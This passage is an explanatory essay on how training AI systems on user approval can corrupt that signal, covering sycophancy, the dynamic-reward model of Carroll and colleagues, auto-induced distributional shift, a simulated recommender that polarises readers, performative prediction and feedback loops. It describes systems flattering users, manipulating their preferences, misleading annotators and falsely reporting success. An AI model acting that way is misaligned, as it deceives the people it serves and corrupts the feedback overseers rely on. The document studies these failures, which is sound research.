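# How optimising AI systems for user approval corrupts the feedback they learn from

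## How user approval becomes a training signal

Many AI systems learn from their users' reactions. A chatbot shows a thumbs-up button under each answer, a video service logs which clips people finish, and the companies use these records to decide how the next version should behave. This assumes that people approve of what helps them. They often do, but they also approve of answers that merely please them or that mislead them, and a system that talks to the same person for months can change what that person likes, believes and expects. Approval can therefore rise while the system's helpfulness stays the same or falls.

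Take a chatbot that gives personal advice, and a user who has quarrelled with her brother. The loop has four steps.

1. The system acts: it advises her to wait for his apology.
2. The user responds. She taps the thumbs-up, or keeps talking, or closes the app.
3. The company records the response. It either treats the response as a reward directly, or gathers many responses and trains a second model to predict them.
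4. Engineers adjust the system so that it produces more of whatever drew good responses, and they release the new version, which advises the same user on her next quarrel.

A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its outputs. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself, which training adjusts. The second model in step 3 is a reward model, which takes in a conversation and returns a score that predicts human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade answers, a reward model learns from their judgments, and an algorithm changes the policy until its answers score higher. A company can also use approval to select a system instead of training it. In an A/B test, the company gives one random group of users the old version and another group the new one, then keeps the version that draws the better response. User approval can therefore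 shape the system even if the company never trains on users' ratings.

An approval signal is any user response that a company takes as evidence that the user benefited. Explicit signals, such as star ratings, thumbs and hearts, are responses the user intends as judgments. Signals are implicit when the company infers a judgment from something the user does for her own reasons, such as clicking, continuing to chat or returning the next day. A production chatbot may use both kinds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, models the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user continues the conversation.

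### Annotators and end users

Language-model developers have usually collected human judgments from paid annotators, who judge conversations that are not their own. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) recruited workers through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and paid them £0.30 for each pair of outputs they scored overall and £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors. Annotators on such jobs have no personal connection to the situation being discussed and lose nothing if the advice is bad.

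*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) distinguishes first-party users, who rate their own interactions, from third-party annotators, who rate other people's. The two groups agree only in part. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 dialogues in which the user's satisfaction rating and the third party's differed by at least two points. Where users had left comments that could explain the gap, the main reason was that users and third parties differed in their patience with the length of the answers. Even without any manipulation, a rating depends on the rater as well as the answer.

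Users and outside annotators are each better judges in some respects. A user who asks about a quarrel with her brother knows him, and knows whether she left out that she started it, but she also wants to have been in the right. By her fiftieth conversation, the assistant has already advised her forty-nine times, whereas an annotator reading a stranger's transcript has no such history with the assistant. A policy can learn to mislead annotators too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) cites work in which RLHF led models to mislead outside annotators into wrong verdicts on factual and coding questions. But a policy has much more opportunity to change a rater gradually and lastingly when the rater is also the user.

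Companies have good reasons to want feedback from end users, and Williams and colleagues list three. The feedback is free, so providers can train continuously without expensive labelling. It serves their commercial interest, because satisfied users use the product more. It also lets a model fit its language and content to each user's tastes, which feedback from a pool of annotators cannot do. However, RLHF usually needs a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, whereas users mostly leave a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Developers therefore need to use one of the existing training methods that accept unpaired labels. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed, have long learned from their users in the same cycle of release and retraining.

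### What a rating measures

A little notation helps to keep the possible faults apart. Let *b* be the benefit of an interaction, meaning how much it in fact helps the user, which the system cannot observe directly. Let θ be the user state: the preferences, beliefs, moods and standards with which she judges the interaction at that time. The approval signal *s* is then

*s* = *g*(*b*, θ) + noise,

where *g* is the user's way of turning an interaction into a response, and the noise covers accidents such as a slipped thumb or a train going into a tunnel.

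*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version. It treats the user as a dynamical system with an internal state *x*, which corresponds to θ. The behaviour that the company observes, *y*, corresponds to *s* and is given by the measurement equation *y* = *g*(*x*, *u*, *w*), where *u* is the AI system's output and *w* is a disturbance. Because *y* depends directly on *u*, an answer's tone or length can change the observed behaviour without any change in benefit. The shorter formula omits *u* to save space, but any analysis of flattery has to include it.

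With an ordinary proxy error, *g* was an inaccurate measure of *b* from the start. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe algorithms that predict something other than what their designers hope to learn. For example, a recommender predicts clicks when its designers want to know users' preferences, but people can click mindlessly. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why chatbot users may give misleading feedback even if no one has changed them. Users like to hear their own views confirmed, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they often cannot see what the system did. If a booking fails but the assistant reports success, the user has no immediate way to know.

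Optimisation makes such errors worse. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because optimising for the measure favours whatever raises it most easily, including things that don't serve its original purpose.

The best-known result of optimising chatbots for user approval is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it. Sycophancy can arise without any change in users, because those who already like praise will approve of it.

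A more accurate reward model does not correct the error of using approval as a proxy for benefit to users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Over ten policy updates, the model's predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the actual rate among live users at *r* = 0.95. The model therefore predicted the reactions well, but the correlation is not evidence that the reactions track benefit to users. The paper also warns that the model, used alone, would put too much weight on positive tone.

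So far θ has been fixed. User feedback differs from most imperfect measures in that the system's own outputs also change θ. Dean and colleagues express this in a second equation, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ), in which the user's next state depends on the current one and on what the system just did. In their toy example of a video service, watch time is the quality of the video multiplied by the viewer's attention span, and after each video the attention span becomes half its old value plus the quality of that video. If the attention span starts at 1 and every video has quality 1, watch time is 1 at first, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. The signal nearly doubles although the quality of the videos never changes, so an engineer who saw only the watch times might conclude that the recommendations had improved.

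### Three causes of a higher rating

Suppose the assistant's average rating for advice on quarrels like this one has risen since last spring. The advice may have improved, with the assistant now asking what the brother said and suggesting a way to make peace. Or the assistant may have started telling users that they are right, which they always liked to hear and now reward with higher ratings. Or the answers may be much the same, but after months of mild flattery users have come to expect it from an adviser and rate answers that contain it more highly.

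Suppose a user rates an answer *s* = *b* + θ*f*, where *b* is the rating it would get without flattery, *f* is the amount of flattery in it, and θ is how much the user cares about flattery.

| | Benefit *b* | Flattery *f* | User state θ | Rating *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last spring | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| The advice improved | 7 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The advice flatters an unchanged user | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
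| The user came to expect flattery | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The company's log contains only the last column. A larger log would not help, because more data would average out the noise but three explanations would still fit the average equally well. Reading the transcripts would reveal the extra flattery in the third row, if somebody looked for it, but not the cause in the fourth row, where the answers are the same as before. Separating the causes requires a measurement from outside the log, such as how the quarrel turned out, or how this user would have rated the same answer in the spring.

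An A/B test has the same weakness. If the new version changes its users during the trial in ways that raise their ratings, those ratings count as a win for it.

The fourth row also matters for what the system learns next. Suppose a frank answer has benefit 7 and no flattery. Last spring it would have scored 7 against 6 for the usual answer, so training would have pushed the policy towards frankness. For the changed user it still scores 7, but the usual answer now scores 8, so training pushes the policy away from frankness. The direction reverses because the user's judgment has changed, even though the frank answer is just as good and the training algorithm is the same.

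### Early warnings

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalised the problem of learning from an unreliable reward before chatbots were trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It distinguishes the true reward of a situation from the reward the agent observes, and connects the two with a corruption function, which may differ between situations. In one example, a household robot finds that the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. In another, a program in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. The paper also recognises that the reward may be corrupted because a human supervisor is deceived or improperly influenced.

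This kind of corruption is harder to deal with than noise because the error has a direction and does not average out. Everitt and colleagues show that, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, every world with a corrupted reward has a twin in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption differs by just enough to produce the same observations. An agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and loses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other. So without assumptions about the corruption, every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy. One such pair is a world where the advice is good and users rate it honestly, and a world where the advice is bad but flattered users give it the same ratings.

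It is also not enough for the learner to know that its reward may be corrupt. The same paper constructs fairly benign environments, with few corrupted states and no traps, in which an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward still does almost as badly as possible, because it has no way to find out which observations to distrust. The analysis assumes that the true reward stays fixed, so it covers a supervisor who gives a false report but not one whose wants have changed.

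Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is mainly about the risk that people may lose control of very capable machines that pursue the wrong objective, but an early example in it concerns social-media algorithms that change what users want. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that an algorithm that maximises the probability of a click can do better by changing a user's preferences, so that her clicks become more predictable, than by showing her what she already likes. He suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in this sense. People often retell the argument as one about users who become easier to satisfy. That wording comes from Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which lists as an open problem how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to change human preferences in that direction. The two ideas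 are close but different, since a predictable person can still be very hard to please.

Russell's argument about incentives is sound, provided that the system can affect its users and that its training credits it with their later clicks. It does not by itself show that existing feeds work this way. Russell goes on to connect these algorithms with the resurgence of fascism, but an algorithm trained only to maximise the next click would also promote extreme material if that material drew clicks today. A more extreme audience is therefore not enough to show that training rewarded the algorithm for making its users more extreme.

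*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) brought the two warnings together with the example of an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant makes the user dependent on addictive games, her preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so her ratings go up. In the paper's formal model, the user's mental state is part of the world the assistant acts on, and corruption is the gap between the preferences she reports and her idealised preferences before any manipulation. The higher ratings are an error under this definition because it assumes that her earlier preferences are the ones that count. The user might disagree, since she now enjoys the games.

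## Why a system can gain by changing its users

The examples of Russell's click-maximising feeds and the assistant that hooks its user on games both assume that a system collecting approval over a long period may collect more by first changing the person who gives it. Whether it does depends on how much approval the system forgoes while changing her, how much more she gives afterwards, and how long the system then has to collect it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model for calculating whether the system gains overall.

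### A decision problem with a changing judge

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem. An ordinary MDP has a set *S* of states the world can be in and a set *A* of actions the system can take. It also has a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function *R* scores every step. For a video service, the state could be the list of clips a viewer has watched, the action could be the next clip, and the reward could be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps.

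The reward function of an MDP never changes. If an action in a given state earns 1 today, it will earn 1 in a year's time. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their dynamic-reward MDP is the tuple

(*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ).

Θ is the set of possible user states. Each user state θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, so the same step can earn different scores from the same person at different times. The transition function becomes *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ), which gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next user state. Here *s* is the state of the world, whereas earlier it was the approval signal, whose role the reward now fills.

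Carroll and colleagues take *R*_θ to be whatever the best available method for learning people's preferences would infer from the user in state θ, so it includes her moods, biases and false beliefs.

One could also treat θ as part of the world, add it to *S*, and go back to an ordinary MDP. This works formally, but the engineer still has to choose whether the user scores each step as she was at the start, as she is at that step, or as she will be at the end. If the engineer doesn't choose, the way the data is collected determines which version is used.

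### The real-time objective

For a recommender, that answer is usually the user as she is at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting target the real-time reward objective. The system maximises the expected value of

Σₜ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), for *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

Recommenders that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning approximate this objective. The algorithm adds up a viewer's clicks over many steps, and each click reflects her preferences at the time. Her earlier preferences play no part in scoring the clips she watches later.

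A policy can raise the sum either by giving the current user what she approves of or by turning her into someone who approves of more. The objective counts both kinds of gain the same way, although it seems fair to let the person who lives through each moment judge it.

In the paper's conspiracy example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state, so the influence lasts only while the system keeps it up. In his natural state Bob scores the influencing action at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Doing nothing earns +10 from the natural Bob and −100 from the influenced one. (These two values come from the paper's example of an AI personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.)

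Suppose the system influences Bob at every step. The first action reaches Bob in his natural state and gives a reward of −100, and each of the other *H* − 1 actions gives 100. The total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100*H* − 200. Influencing Bob is better for the system only if this total exceeds 10*H*, the reward for leaving him alone.

| Horizon *H* | Influence at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
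| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing the user yields more total reward than doing nothing when *H* is greater than about 2.2, which means three or more steps. This agrees with the paper's statement that influence is optimal for any horizon above 2. More generally, let *c* be the reward the system loses on the influencing step, compared with doing nothing, and let *d* be the extra reward it gets on each later step. Influence yields more total reward when (*H* − 1)*d* > *c*. For Bob, *c* is 110 and *d* is 90.

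Many algorithms have no fixed horizon and multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If the interaction with Bob never ended, influencing him would increase the system's total discounted reward for any γ above 0.55. Designers who want a system to plan ahead choose values much closer to 1.

The calculation shows that a system can gain by influencing its users, but not that doing so is wrong. The same numbers also fit the personal trainer, which nudges a tired woman to get off her sofa and exercise, and she is glad of the nudges once she is energised. Which version of a person should count is a separate question, and anyone who adopts the real-time objective settles it without arguing for the answer.

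A system can also gain by influencing a user who prefers inaction both before and after she changes. In another of the paper's examples, the user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in her changed state. She prefers inaction by five points in both states. Yet over ten steps inaction scores 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping scores 185, because she rates everything 20 points higher in the changed state. Adding these scores treats a point as worth the same in either state. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons between a person's selves at different times. A company that adds up its users' thumbs-up ratings makes the same comparison.

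### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. It looks like a remedy in Bob's case because that case depends on the number of steps.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. If it takes 20 conversations to make a user dependent, a system that learns only from the total reward over five conversations is never rewarded for the dependence. A short horizon can also leave too little time to make up for the reward lost while influencing the user, as with Bob when *H* is 2.

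For long horizons, the paper proves a theorem about simple cases with two user states, deterministic transitions and no way back to the original state. Suppose that, after the user has been influenced, some policy earns a higher average reward per step than any policy can earn without the influence. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is optimal under the real-time objective influences the user. This is because the system loses only a fixed amount of reward in moving the user to the new state, while the advantage in average reward accumulates with every step and eventually exceeds that loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the same reasoning applies to him.

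The conditions are weak in that a very small advantage is enough, provided it lasts, but the influence must raise average approval. Some changes in a user lower approval. For example, a user who learns to recognise weak advice will rate it lower, so a system with a long horizon gains by not teaching her to recognise it.

Clickbait shows how a short horizon can do harm. A misleading headline gets a click now, but the disillusioned reader clicks less later. A system that counts only the next click will choose the headline, while one that counts later clicks too will avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that a longer horizon might reward slower strategies, such as getting viewers addicted.

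Some kinds of influence increase total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, each step without influence gives a reward of 1. The first two influencing steps give −10 each, the third gives 9, and the reward then falls by 1 with each further step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would therefore create the incentive to influence users, and lengthening it again to 20 would remove it.

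It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has, because a system that makes no plan can still learn to optimise an outcome over many steps. Suppose a video service picks one clip at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. The session's watch time depends on the clips that follow, and the service retrains its predictor on the sessions its own choices produced. Each retraining estimates how well the current policy does over a session, and each choice of the top-scoring clip improves on that policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that these are the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the service ends up with the policy that full reinforcement learning on session watch time would have found. Real services fall short of these conditions,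 and they also filter and reorder their lists, so how close they come to that policy is an open question.

### Incentives without intentions

These calculations don't assume that the system intends to change anyone. Training produces variations in behaviour and keeps those that score higher. If a variation scores higher because it changed the user, training keeps it, just as it would keep one that scored higher because it gave a better answer.

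*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs, as when a recommender alters its audience. The paper distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if acting on it would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to act on it more often than chance, and it is pursued if the learner actually does so. An incentive to cause distributional shift can be present for years while the training method keeps it hidden, and a seemingly harmless change of method can then reveal it.

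They tested this in environments simple enough for a learner to pursue any incentive it could detect. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward, and cooperating adds 1 to the next one. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −1/2. The agents had a discount factor of zero, meaning their training gave no weight to later rewards, so they should have defected. Cooperation represents investing in a change to the environment, and here it counts as the failure. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

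Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, the loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the agents with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes their learning settings. With this loop, large populations often learned to cooperate. Each agent's learning rule was as short-sighted as before, but an agent that had happened to cooperate had improved its own environment. It therefore scored higher at the next comparison, and the outer loop copied it. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more likely.

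One explanation is that the outer loop judges agents over a longer period than the agents' own training does. When the researchers replaced it with a different outer algorithm that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, as this explanation predicts. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. This is likely because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. The same correlation can lead to cooperation without any outer loop. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero, but only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory and a chosen starting state. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

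To check the mechanism, the researchers rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that no agent stayed to benefit from its own investment. Cooperation fell nearly to its level under ordinary training.

An A/B test can also act as an outer loop. A team might train each version of a chatbot to please users in a single reply, then choose between versions by how many users each one retains after a month. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, but it has the structure they describe, because the later effects of a reply can influence the selection but not the training.

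Their other simulation is closer to a real product. A small neural network recommends news to ten types of user and learns to predict which of ten types of article each will choose. Showing a user an article always increases her interest in its topic. It also makes users of her type more or less likely to come back, depending on how much they like the article. Over 20 trials, selecting among 20 networks by accuracy raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and it also changed the users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

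The shift was built into the environment, and even networks without the outer loop caused it. Selection increased the shift, even among networks of equal accuracy, but only above 60% accuracy. Below that, the selected networks shifted their users less than the others did. Rotation did not help in this environment. The result also depended on the audience changing faster than individual interests. This finding suggests that average approval can also rise when nothing has improved, because the users who were hard to please have left.

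### A simulated feed that polarises its readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a reinforcement-learning recommender that offers one reader 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for every click. The user state θ consists of the reader's probabilities of clicking on an article from each of the three sources. The recommender observes how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the reader clicked, but not the probabilities themselves.

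| Simulated reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One rule lets the system influence its users. When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the probability cannot exceed 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing readers, and centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and they call it a great simplification.

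Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.999 on readers drawn at random from the five, then ran 10,000 test episodes for each reader. With left-wing readers, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of reader it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles to the readers, who had by then become more partisan. It followed the same pattern with right-wing readers, with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped. The centrist, whom the agent could not change, got recommendations that fitted her initial preferences. The agent also used the three phases on four partisan readers it had not been trained on.

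A rough calculation shows why the second phase increases total clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the agent already knows that the reader is the strong-left one. Showing her a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she clicks on it with probability 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing article. But it also raises her probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.44, so eight later left-wing articles more than make up the loss. Seven right-wing articles raise that probability to its ceiling. If the agent then shows her 23 left-wing articles, it can expect about 18 clicks in total, compared with 12 if all 30 articles were left-wing.

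Each click in the simulation is genuine, and the rule that awards 1 for it stays intact. Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that this differs from cases in which an agent interferes with its own reward function. Here the agent changes the reader, who is part of the environment it is supposed to act on, so an auditor who inspected the reward code would find nothing wrong. Inspecting the feed might not reveal the problem either, because halfway through the episode a left-wing reader has seen articles from all three sources, which an auditor looking for an echo chamber could mistake for healthy variety.

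The simulation is less informative about how much the agent gained. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the agent with a crude policy that recommends ten articles at random and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. The crude policy earned similar rewards, but it also polarises readers, because about three of its ten random articles come from the side the reader opposes. This weakens both interpretations of the result. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly converged on the polarising policy when a policy without that strategy did about as well. A more hopeful interpretation is that a designer could give up the polarising strategy and lose few clicks. A cleaner test would retrain the agent in a simulation where recommendations don't change preferences, then compare the two policies. The paper uses this comparison to define the exploitation of user tampering.

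### When the argument fails

A system can learn to change its users for higher reward only if the users can be influenced, the system finds a way to influence them, and doing so gains more reward than it loses.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's centrist does not meet the first condition, so the agent simply served her. Bob meets it only while the system keeps pressuring him. A system that interacts with each user only once cannot gain later approval by changing her, though it can still flatter her during that interaction. Both simulations assume that users can be influenced, so neither is evidence about how far real people's preferences shift, or for how long.

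A system can easily learn to gain by changing its users in a simulation with three actions and 30 steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. They avoided deep Q-learning, which is more practical at industrial scale, because it might have settled on a harmless policy even where a tampering one scored higher. A commercial feed chooses among vast numbers of items, and the effect of one clip on a viewer's clicks six months later is small compared with the effect of everything else that happens to her, so a learner may never detect it. More data and stronger learners make detection more likely, and Krueger and colleagues' 60% threshold suggests that a system could show no sign of the problem until it became good at its main task. Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question whether today's recommenders have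 discovered how to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

The simulated feed favours the argument most by understating what a recommender can lose while it influences a reader. The simulated readers sit through a run of articles they dislike and are still there for the second half. A real reader might close the app after the fourth one, and the recommender would then lose all her later clicks as well. Influence also stops being worthwhile when there is little left to gain, as with a partisan who already clicks at the maximum rate. Flattery has neither problem at the start, because most users enjoy it from the first message. A chatbot that flatters its users until they come to expect it gains approval while it changes them. The loss from influencing them, *c* in the notation used for Bob, is then zero or less, so any lasting gain makes the influence worthwhile.

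## What happens when models and preferences change together

A system can also change its users when nothing in its training rewards the change. A company that retrains on last month's clicks is only trying to fit that data, but the clicks came from people who had spent the month looking at what the previous version chose for them. The new version therefore fits users whom the old one helped to shape. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even recommenders that aren't trained to plan ahead can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in what people want.

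### Retraining on data the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, the rate makes her more likely to default.

Ordinary supervised learning looks for the model with the smallest expected error on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, each model *m* has its own distribution *D*(*m*), the data that a company collects after it deploys *m*. The performative risk of a model is its expected error on those data:

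PR(*m*) = E[loss(*z*; *m*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*m*).

A model's performative risk is its error on the data that result from deploying it, so the model both makes the predictions and affects the data that test them. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. When a performatively stable model is deployed, no other model has a lower error on the resulting data, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

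The paper's example of a biased coin shows how the two differ. Suppose the coin represents a reader who may or may not click on an article, and *X* is +1 for articles on her favourite topic and −1 for the rest. The model predicts a click with probability 1/2 + *mX*. The true probability is 1/2 + *μX* + *εmX*, where *μ* is her own taste and *ε* is how strongly the prediction influences her clicks, perhaps because the site gives more prominence to articles it expects her to click on. If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2 and *m* starts at 0, successive rounds of retraining change *m* to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and it approaches the stable value *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.25. The model then predicts that she will click on 75% of articles on her favourite topic, and she does. An engineer who checked the predictions against her clicks would find them accurate, although her own taste alone would have produced 70%.

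The optimal value is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.33. That model is biased, since it predicts that the reader will click 83% of the time and she clicks 77% of the time. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the inflated prediction makes her more likely to click and therefore easier to predict. This is a small example of Russell's argument that a system can gain by making people more predictable. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. If a company used these methods on the people it serves, its system would again have an incentive to influence them, as a planning system does. Simple retraining has no such incentive, but it still moved the reader from 70% to 75%.

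Retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and has enough curvature, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can fail to converge without these conditions. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so with retraining the model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

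Their framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails when people have memories, because a company that brings back an old feed will show it to readers whom the feed has already changed. Researchers who study recommenders therefore model the user's state separately.

### Runaway interests in recommender models

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item as a number. The higher the number, the likelier she is to click on the item. In their main example, her interest rises by a small step when she clicks and falls by the same step when she sees the item and ignores it. With a step of 0.01, a user whose interest is 1 clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average. At −1, it falls by the same amount. At 0, it stays level on average,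 but once it is above or below 0, it tends to move further away.

The paper calls a user's interest in an item strongly degenerate if it moves ever further from its starting point and never comes back. This happens if the service never stops showing the item, each change in interest is limited in size, and the average change stays clearly positive when interest is high and clearly negative when it is low.

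The researchers then simulated five recommenders, each of which showed a user 5 of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Four soon narrowed both their recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. The fifth picked items at random, and her interests still drifted, but slowly. A recommender given her exact interests changed them faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, and one given the rate at which her interest in each item could grow changed them fastest. Greater accuracy, which companies usually pursue for its own sake, therefore sped up the drift. The most effective remedy was a steady supply of new items, because a service can then limit how often it shows any one of them.

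The simulation drew each item's step size at random between −0.01 and 0.01. If the step is negative, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, so high interest tends to fall back. Jiang and colleagues state that interest diverges for every item, but by their own condition this is true only of the half with positive steps.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders infer from one click what else a person might like. Their recommender describes the user and each item by a list of features, scores how well the two lists match, and converts the score into a predicted probability that she will like the item. The user then likes items with positive scores more often than predicted, and items with negative scores less often. For a moderately sensitive user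 and a score of 0.5, the predicted probability is 62% and the true one is 79%. When the recommender raises its estimate, her preference moves beyond the new estimate as well.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the recommender's description of the user then grows more extreme with every update. The proof requires only that the items vary along every feature and that the recommender doesn't start from a blank description. The result depends largely on how the paper defines the user, whose true preferences are always more extreme than the system currently predicts.

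### Evidence from real recommenders

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook users for whom more than a quarter of the videos recommended over a week had contained borderline nudity. For three weeks, they cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these users and left the ranking unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment measured exposure and engagement, so it can't show whether the videos had changed what people wanted. The rise in engagement is at least as consistent with users having tired of the videos as with their having developed a taste for them.

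The observational studies that Jiang and colleagues review have mixed results. An analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens found that the range of films people were offered and watched narrowed over time. A study of Facebook found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit their exposure to opposing political views. Three studies of online news found evidence against echo chambers or filter bubbles.

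*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, starts from a similar conflict. In automated audits, a program that blindly follows recommendations ends up at increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false material. But records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. The paper's simulation could explain the difference. If users get little value from extreme content, they decline it when it appears, and the recommender learns to show less of it.

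*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic, and cites studies from 2025 and 2026 for the claim that recommenders built for engagement produce polarisation as a by-product. The audits and browsing records can't settle the matter, because an audit program has no preferences to change and a browsing record shows what someone visited but not what she would have wanted without the recommender. The audit and browsing studies do weaken the claim that recommendations are the main route to extreme material, but both methods could miss a slow change in everyday tastes.

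### A generator that learns from its users' picks

A recommender selects from items that other people made, so unpopular items stay in the catalogue, but a generative model can stop producing such items altogether. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that retrains on the outputs its users pick while the users' preferences move towards what the model produces.

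Each round of their model has three steps.

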